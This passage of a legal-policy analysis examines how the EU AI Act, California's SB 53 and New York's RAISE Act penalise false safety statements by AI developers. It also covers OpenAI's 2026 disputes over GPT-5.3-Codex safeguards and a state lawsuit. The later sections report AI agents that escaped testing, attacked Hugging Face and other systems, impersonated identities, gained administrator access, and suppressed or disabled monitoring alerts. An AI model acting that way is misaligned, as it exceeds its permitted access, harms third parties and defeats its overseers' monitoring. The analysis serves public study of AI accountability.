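A small provider that cannot afford a test can avoid misleading the Commission by writing "we did not test fine-tuning". But if its model has systemic risk, the provider may also be admitting a breach of Article 55, which carries the same maximum fine as a false answer, so it might be tempted to give a false answer instead. Article 101 does not list candor among the factors that reduce a fine, so the Commission would have to use its discretion to treat an honest admission more leniently than a false assurance.

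## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: civil fines for false statements about catastrophic risk

California and New York have also passed laws that fine AI companies for careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones, but the fines are much smaller than the EU's. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and forbid them from misdescribing it to anyone, but neither requires an officer to swear that a model is safe.

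### What SB 53 forbids

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This ban covers every company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they have carried out or complied with their frontier AI framework, the published document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

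Any frontier developer could break the law by making a false claim about risk, such as "Our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon." The rule against false claims about compliance applies only to large developers. It would cover a
statement like "We gave outside testers two weeks with the model, as our framework requires."

Neither ban specifies an audience, so a developer could break the law in a letter to a state official, a system card, a blog post or a conference talk. In this respect, the bans are broader than section 1001, which covers only matters within the federal government's jurisdiction. The wording also covers exaggeration, so a company could be liable for inventing a danger to make its model sound powerful.

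Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that makes the same false statement. The attorney general might still be able to act against it under California's unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. SB 53 does not penalize the officer who signs a document, as the perjury clause in earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have.

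The law does not cover most downstream users, because few of them use anything like 10^26 operations. It is less clear about what the original developer is responsible for saying about modified copies. The ban covers statements about risk from "its frontier models", and a court would have to decide whether a copy is still the developer's after an outsider has retrained it. Trade associations asked legislators to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, but the final text has no such exclusion.

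### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

Developers publish most of the required information on their own websites. A large developer must publish its framework. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

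Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

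Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow the theft of model weights or a loss of control. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. If a developer discovers months after release that its model can do something dangerous, that discovery is not a critical safety incident. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to correct its old transparency report either, although repeating the old assurance would be a new false statement.

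A developer's quarterly summaries must cover "any assessment" it has made, so a developer that made none has nothing to send. The 2023 federal order had the same weakness. The framework partly makes up for this, because it must describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the attorney general can fine a large developer for not following it. But the developer decides what to promise in the framework, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires state-of-the-art testing.

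The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption protects sensitive details, but it also prevents outside experts from comparing what a company told the state with what it told the public.

### Which risks count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much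 the same form.

Whether a risk was foreseeable can determine whether a statement about it was false. Suppose a developer writes that its model poses no catastrophic risk, and a year later somebody invents a technique that gets the model to give competent advice on weapons. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the technique, the danger was not a "catastrophic risk" under the statute when the developer made the statement, so the statement was true and the developer would not need an excuse. The developer would be in a much worse position if it had published the model's weights and a user had removed the safeguards, since developers know that users do this.

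SB 53 doesn't specify whose foresight counts. Under SB 1047, a developer could apparently have been responsible for a risk that a competitor had discovered and kept secret. A court would more naturally read SB 53 to cover risks that a competent developer in the same position would have foreseen. SB 53 also doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes material. A one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths surely qualifies, but people could reasonably disagree about a one-in-a-million chance.

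The definition also excludes some hacking, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the earlier example of a customer who blacked out a region, the attack would probably qualify if the customer gave the model one instruction and left it to work. It probably would not qualify if the customer directed each step. A developer's false assurance about that kind of help might therefore fall outside the ban, even though a model that only helps a skilled attacker can still be dangerous.

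If the risk meets the definition of catastrophic risk, the state can act before anyone is harmed. For example, if an officer has read that testers took control of a simulated power grid but writes that they failed, the company is exposed to a fine as soon as the statement goes out. The final version of SB 1047 had no clear penalty for such a lie.

### An excuse with two conditions

Both bans exempt a statement only if it was "made in good faith" and was "reasonable under the circumstances". The table shows how these conditions apply to the mental states that American law usually distinguishes, assuming that the statement was false and important.

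| What the developer knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Can the state fine a large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tested carefully and was wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| It sincerely believed the statement but had not tested an obvious use | Yes | No | Yes |
| It knew its tests were too weak to support the statement | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| It cancelled a test to avoid learning the result | No | No | Yes |
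| It knew the statement was false | No | No | Yes |

Because SB 53's good-faith exception also requires the statement to be reasonable, the standard is close to negligence, as in the EU. An executive who declines to investigate a one-in-ten chance that a model is dangerous may not meet the federal test for willful blindness, but the executive's assurance that the model is safe would very likely be unreasonable under SB 53.

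Reasonable testing may not be enough if the wording is careless. The exception depends on whether the *statement* was reasonable, so a developer that failed to elicit a capability in 300 careful attempts and then wrote "the model cannot do this" could have trouble qualifying, even if its testing was excellent. On the same reading, the paralegal's sincerity would not make it reasonable for Cruise to leave the drafting to him.

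SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith. Courts often expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, and a developer would hold most of the evidence anyway.

The good-faith exception applies only to the bans on false statements, so an honest company could still be fined for other violations. The attorney general can also fine a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document" or for breaking its own framework, and neither violation has a good-faith exception. If a developer accidentally leaves a test result out of its transparency report, the state could treat the omission as a misleading statement, which the exception can cover, or as a noncompliant report, which it apparently can't. A court should resist the second reading when the developer's only fault is an honest factual error, but the text does not require it to.

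### How California's bill changed in 2025

In July 2025, California's SB 53 had one ban, which covered false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management and made no exception for honest mistakes. The bill did not yet specify the size of the fine, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing. The committee proposed amendments that included annual outside audits from 2030.

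Later versions had a maximum fine of $10 million. On September 5, legislators cut it to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on September 11, lists both changes among those made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. But they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, which required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version and requires more than 50 in the final one.

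The good-faith exception fixed a defect in the July text, which did not mention the speaker's state of mind. Under that text, the state could have argued that a developer was liable for a careful statement that later proved wrong.

It is harder to justify lowering the maximum fine at the same time. If the law excuses false statements that were both honest and reasonable, only careless or dishonest companies can be fined for them, and they have a weaker case for a low maximum. The fine also covers late reports and other failures, for which $10 million might sometimes be excessive, but the attorney general could have sought less in those cases and the courts could have imposed less. Legislators could also have kept a higher maximum for deliberate lies alone.

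Dropping the audits may have mattered as much as cutting the fine, because an auditor with access to the test logs could notice if a published summary left out the worst run.

### New York: a lower standard of fault and lower fines

New York started with a narrower ban and much larger fines. As passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) provided that a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the act required. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court to order the developer to stop the violation.

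Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The bans and the good-faith exception in the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, and the definition of catastrophic risk is the same.

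| | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | In or about required documents | Any statement about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about their frameworks | The same as amended RAISE |
| Fault | Knowledge that the statement was false or misleading | Any fault, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable | The same as amended RAISE |
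| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Special whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's summary, treats the amendment mainly as a way to make compliance easier. The amendment cut the fines for false statements by 90%, but it also removed the state's burden of proving that the company knew its statement was false and extended the ban to statements made anywhere. From 2027, a company could be fined for sincerely assuring the public, after very little testing, that its model is harmless, which the 2025 ban did not prohibit.

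The amendment also removed the word "omissions". A developer that reports nine reassuring tests and hides the tenth still risks liability, because a half-truth is misleading. If a developer says nothing about a danger, the state would have to show that a required document was incomplete.

New York also dropped a record-keeping requirement that would have helped to prove that a developer lied. The 2025 text required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The final text requires them to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but not the test records.

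In other respects New York is stricter than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details, and the office can charge them $1,000 for each day they fail to correct false information in it. This small penalty is rather well designed, because it increases the longer the error lasts. Legislators could have done the same for errors in safety reports.

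The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that both laws could be "prime targets" for the Trump administration, which has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. A federal law could also override both laws. For now, a company that publishes one false system card may be liable in both states.

### Does the ban make companies say less?

Fines for false statements may lead lawyers at AI companies to advise researchers to publish less, because a company that says nothing about a danger cannot misdescribe it. The public could then know less than it did before the law, even though the law was meant to inform it.

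The business groups that opposed SB 53 made a similar argument. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the Assembly committee that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" risked punishing developers who acted in good faith. They asked for 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a fine. Legislators added the good-faith exception but not the correction period.

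Supporters can reply that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments, and that it excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. This reply is strong for the required disclosures but weaker for anything companies publish beyond them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described how experts had struggled to get useful answers from the model and explained why one of the company's own tests was unreliable. A summary could probably have omitted both. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but does not reward them for it.

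A developer that trims its reports also takes a risk, because cutting only the bad results would make the rest misleading. The safest way to say less is to cut the good results too, but few companies want to publish a report with no reassurance in it. If the ban on false statements makes executives more hesitant to declare a model harmless, the public loses little of value.

Anthropic published that detailed system card more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, so the ban on false statements did not stop at least one large developer from disclosing details. But Anthropic is only one company, and it supported the bill, so its example is weak evidence about other developers. Smaller frontier developers can more easily say nothing about catastrophic risk, because their transparency reports do not have to discuss it. They also have less reason to fear discussing it, since SB 53 sets no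 fine for their false statements.

Developers have more reason to be vague in their frameworks than in their test results, because a large developer that is truthful about every test can still be fined for breaking a promise in its framework. A cautious company would promise to "consider" outside testing rather than to carry it out. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, and the committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. New York requires a description "in detail", which may reduce the vagueness a little. Both states require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it should not be able to weaken a danger threshold quietly.

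Companies could also object that the ban violates the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies. The states would have a strong case for punishing a false report to an official or a false claim about a product, but a weaker one for punishing a chief executive who plays down AI risk in a debate about legislation, which the ban's wording could also cover.

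### What a $1 million fine can deter

For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be about $15 million. The difference is much greater for bigger companies. The table assumes an invented one-in-five chance that the state detects and proves a false statement. It also assumes that a court then imposes the full $1 million, so the expected fine is $200,000. For simplicity, the table treats a dollar and a euro as equal.

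| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to take in $200,000 | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 3.5 hours | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 21 minutes | $150 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 5 minutes | $600 million |

Suppose a developer could launch a model a week early by hiding a bad test result. Let *G* be the profit it would gain, *q* the chance that the state catches it, *F* the fine, and *L* everything else it would lose if caught, such as customers and legal costs. If the company cares only about money, it will tell the truth when

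$$q(F + L) > G$$

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, if launching early brings in extra profit equal to a tenth of a week's revenue, *G* is about $960,000, well above the expected fine of $200,000. Under the $10 million maximum that California abandoned in September 2025, the expected fine would have been $2 million, enough to make the lie unprofitable, so the cut could change this company's decision.

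For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, *G* is about $38 million. A fine of $1 million or $10 million makes no real difference, but a one-in-five chance of the EU's maximum fine would cost $120 million on average. A fine linked to revenue deters both companies, but a fixed fine suitable for the smaller one is trivial for the larger.

California could increase the total fine by counting each false document as a separate violation, and from 2027 New York could add its own fine. A developer that repeated a lie in a system card, a quarterly summary and a press release might then owe a few million dollars. But neither statute specifies how to count violations, and a court might well treat the three statements as a single violation.

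The one-in-five figure may be optimistic. California's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the bill (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025), although this estimate seems to concern an earlier version. The staff would include secretaries and computer specialists as well as lawyers. The first public accusations against a developer came in 2026. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Fortune, 2026), and the state sued the company over hacking by its AI agents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

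### Reputation and court orders

The calculation looks more promising once it includes *L*. At the same one-in-five chance, the developer with $500 million in revenue would need to fear total losses of about $4.8 million for honesty to be the cheaper choice. With a $1 million fine, other losses would need to make up the remaining $3.8 million, which is less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. A canceled contract with a hospital system or government agency could easily cost it that much. Cruise also lost far more from its incomplete report than it paid in fines.

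Fear of reputational harm is an unreliable substitute for a larger fine. To be deterred by it, the developer with $20 billion in revenue would have to expect losses of about $190 million, which is possible but far from certain. Customers might forgive a company whose model is clearly the best, and the public may never hear of a lie in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services unless the attorney general sues.

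A court order can be a greater threat than a fine because it can take away what a developer gained by lying. For example, a developer that released a model a week early could be made to withdraw it for a week. SB 53 has no clause on such orders, and New York removed the one in its 2025 text, but both laws leave the states' other powers in place. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. A New York statute does the same for repeated or persistent illegality in business, though a single false statement might not qualify. Even if a court did act, it might only order the company to correct the statement and leave the model on the market.

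### Employees who report a false statement

Information from employees could deter false statements more than a modest increase in the fine would. If it raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, a total loss of $1.9 million if caught would be enough to deter the smaller developer, and the fine would make up more than half of that. An employee who read the original test report can also tell investigators what to look for.

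SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer must not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. They do not have to show that anyone is in danger, so a tester can report a false statement in a system card even if the model is probably harmless. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule.

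An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The employee can ask for a quick court order and, after winning the case, for legal fees.

These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. They also do not cover outside testers or auditors, as the Assembly committee acknowledged, because legislators removed contractors in September 2025. Yet these people may be the first to see that a company has misdescribed their results. Employees in other jobs, such as a lawyer or a paralegal who drafts reports, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

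RAISE has no whistleblower section. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employee protections, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. Workers in New York can use the state's general labor law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. That law also covers some individual contractors, so an independent tester could be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

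California also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. This procedure may help the state even if the employee never contacts it. Once a tester's warning has reached the directors, the company will find it hard to argue that those responsible for its public statements did not know about it, or that repeating the old assurance without checking was reasonable.

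## OpenAI in California in 2026: a watchdog complaint and a state lawsuit

During SB 53's first year in force, OpenAI faced two public accusations of misdescribing its safety measures. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its published framework when it released a coding model. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out during testing. The Midas Project relied on SB 53, while Bonta appears to have relied on much older laws. OpenAI says that it complied with SB 53 and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has.

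### GPT-5.3-Codex: two readings of one rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. In effect, OpenAI was saying the model might be able to help cause significant harm through hacking.

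According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

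OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

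The Midas Project reads the duty as triggered by the high rating alone, which OpenAI itself had announced. OpenAI reads it as also depending on how autonomous the model was, which is much harder to establish.

### Measuring autonomy without a definitive test

OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used proxy tests while it worked on better ones. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, confirmed that judgment.

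The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The objection is only partly convincing, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind. But the older model's lead gave OpenAI good reason to distrust a proxy result suggesting that the newer model lacked autonomy.

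No developer could have met a demand for definitive proof, so what a developer does while the answer is uncertain matters more. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, it applied them. OpenAI, by its own account, considered the lack of evidence for autonomy enough reason not to add the safeguards. A framework that stated whether to add safeguards when the evidence is uncertain would have prevented much of the dispute.

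If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI complied with its framework only if its reading was correct and the model lacked long-range autonomy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neutral lawyer puts the chance that OpenAI's reading was correct at 75 percent, and a neutral scientist puts the chance that the model lacked this autonomy at 80 percent. If the two questions are independent, the chance that OpenAI complied is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", which most readers would take to mean a probability higher than 60 percent.

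### Was any of it a false statement?

OpenAI made several claims in its defense, and different evidence would disprove each of them.

| OpenAI's claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The model completed the full testing and governance process | Records showing that staff skipped a step |
| The model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy on proxy tests | A proxy result that did show it |
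| The framework did not call for the extra safeguards | A court's agreement with the Midas Project's reading, or proof that the model had long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI is confident that it complied | Serious doubts inside the company at the time |

The top two claims are about past events, and an investigator could check them against OpenAI's files. Only the claim about the framework is in dispute. Even if it is false, it might not violate SB 53, which excuses a false statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

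The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) shows how a court might examine good faith when the wording is unclear. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programs. They allegedly reported their higher list prices even though most customers paid less, then argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their reading reasonable. The Court held unanimously that whether the companies had knowingly submitted false claims depended on what they believed at the time, so a reasonable interpretation offered afterwards was not enough to clear them.

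Under this decision, messages written before the release would be especially relevant to OpenAI's case. OpenAI acted in good faith if staff had always understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy, but not if they had planned to add the safeguards, ran out of time and then found the narrower reading. It helps OpenAI that it published its reading in the system card, with the model and before the Midas Project complained, so anyone who read the card knew which rule the company thought it was following.

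The reasonableness condition is more of a problem for OpenAI. By calling its wording ambiguous, the company accepted that a careful reader could have understood the framework as a promise to add safeguards to every model with a high rating. If OpenAI never intended to make that promise, the framework itself may be misleading, and SB 53 also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Clarifying unclear rules would have taken OpenAI little effort, and The Midas Project argued that the company should have done so before releasing the model.

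A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would be simpler than a claim that it lied about it, because SB 53's good-faith exception would not apply. A court would still have to decide how to read the framework's ambiguous wording. In contract disputes, California courts may resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the document, which would favor the Midas Project. But when a statute that imposes penalties is ambiguous, courts tend to read it in the defendant's favor. A framework is neither a contract nor a statute, so a judge could take either approach. The argument for reading it against OpenAI seems stronger, because the company chose the wording and could have changed it at any time.

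A contested reading and an uncertain measurement are therefore weak grounds for calling OpenAI's defense a false statement, unless internal records show that the company didn't believe it. They are better grounds for alleging a breach. Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own safety plans but may not violate them or lie about them.

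### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. About 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions, according to the complaint as summarized in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. The attack is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because the agents ran on experimental models.

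Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about this, and then thwarted the investigation. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not know them first-hand, and it still has to prove them.

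The complaint alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that the agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

### Why the state used older laws

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A loss of control generally meets that threshold only if it kills or injures someone.

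The reporting threshold does not limit the ban on false statements, so Bonta could in principle have invoked that ban, but he does not seem to have done so. The complaint's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, also omits SB 53 from its list of alleged violations. This is a little surprising, because Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, and that failure would also breach SB 53.

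The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "fraudulent" covers any practice likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that it knew its statement was false, or that any customer believed it. An honest and reasonable mistake, which SB 53 excuses, might not be an excuse under this law.

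OpenAI could argue that this defeats the purpose of SB 53's good-faith exception. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But the court distinguished between making conduct lawful and not making it unlawful. SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements from its own ban but doesn't declare them lawful for all purposes, so OpenAI would probably lose this argument. If it does, the exception added in September 2025 protects companies much less than legislators may have supposed.

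Another precedent bears on whether the law covers statements like OpenAI's alleged assurances about its internal testing, which customers never see. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the same court let a consumer sue over Nike's public defense of working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The court treated factual claims about a company's own operations, addressed to likely buyers, as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less than political debate. An assurance that OpenAI tests its models in secure environments looks similar.

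### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

The state seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A defendant would owe $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, only if it had committed 400 violations. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as a violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000.

The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If violations were counted in a similar way, a safety assurance that reached a million Californians could in theory cost each defendant $2.5 billion. The actual penalty would probably be much lower, because judges have wide discretion over the amount and a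 company can challenge an excessive total as unconstitutional. Still, a penalty that grows with the audience suits a false public assurance better than SB 53's fixed maximum does.

The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits it gained through unfair competition, and it seeks a court order requiring the company to change its practices. Vinyas finds the request for changed practices rather vague, and notes that other states suing OpenAI have asked for specific remedies. These range from mandatory disclosure of incidents to a halt in evaluating or developing new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. An order to disclose incidents would address misstatements most directly, because OpenAI would have a continuing duty to report and the court could punish false reports.

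### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement. California's broad definition of a public nuisance includes obstructing the free use of property in a way that affects a considerable number of people. The state argues that the attacks did this and that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

The best-known modern precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), in which an appeals court held companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. OpenAI's knowledge of the danger would therefore matter, and the state's lawyers point out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Using those warnings as evidence could make other developers more reluctant to speak openly about risk. But the state argues that OpenAI did not act on its warnings,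 and a company that had acted on its own would have little to fear from them.

### Three kinds of communication

The law distinguishes sharply between what OpenAI told the public, what it told investigators and what it declined to tell them, but press accounts of the suit tend to conflate the three.

| | What the state alleges | Main legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Statements to the public | OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure testing environments that it did not have | Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, without proof of intent |
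| Statements to the state | OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times | None if the statement is true; perjury if a witness knowingly lies under oath |
| Refusals to answer | OpenAI gave investigators very little in response to subpoenas | A court order to comply, and punishment for contempt if the company disobeys it |

### What OpenAI told the public

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That account helps OpenAI against a charge of lying, since a company that did not know its monitoring had failed could have praised it sincerely. But it also makes the assurance harder to defend as true, which matters more under a law that does not require knowledge that the statement was false.

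The state alleges in its complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. This wording leaves open whether the company was careless in missing the signs or at least reckless in ignoring them. Bonta was less cautious in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Whether OpenAI missed or ignored the signs has little effect on liability under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge must consider willfulness when setting the penalty.

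It is fairer to hold a developer strictly to a statement about monitoring than to one about capabilities. OpenAI decides what its monitoring software records and who reads the alerts, so it can check whether oversight is constant. It is harder for a company to know whether a testing environment is secure enough to hold a particular model, because that depends partly on the model's hacking ability. For example, a company can verify the statement "We isolate our test models from the internet," but "Our models cannot get out" is a conclusion about capabilities that a single escape would disprove.

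One of the state's complaints, that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, deserves some skepticism. Developers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If courts treated removing them as wrongdoing, companies would learn less about their models and have less to tell regulators. It would be better to ask whether OpenAI contained and monitored the experimental models as well as it said it did.

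In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both against the company. Both are also evidence of OpenAI's candor, but an unqualified promise of robust monitoring made after their publication would be difficult to excuse as an honest mistake.

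In its Unfair Competition Law claim, the state also counts the agents' use of impersonation to enter other people's systems among OpenAI's own fraudulent acts, according to Vinyas's summary. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would struggle to show whose intent was behind an AI agent's false identity. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require intent, but the state would still have to show that an unplanned act by a test agent was one of OpenAI's business practices.

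### What OpenAI told the state

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The figure in the state's press release is "at least 80". In the complaint's introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators, but not of giving them a false number.

The state claims that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 28 of the 80 or more incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

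Whether 28 was a misstatement depends on how OpenAI presented it. "We have identified 28 incidents" would be false if the company already knew of 80, but "Here are 28 incidents that affected other organizations" could be true if the rest affected only OpenAI's own systems. The company may also have found some of the incidents after it published the lower figure. An investigator would need to know when OpenAI discovered each incident and how it defined incidents for each count. Without a common definition, "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that ignored an instruction to one that attacked a hospital.

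OpenAI's lawyers may regret the answer, since the state used it in a lawsuit within weeks. Other companies may become more guarded as a result. But the European Commission has also asked OpenAI how many incidents there were, and a company that gives one regulator a low number risks having another contradict it.

### What OpenAI did not tell the state

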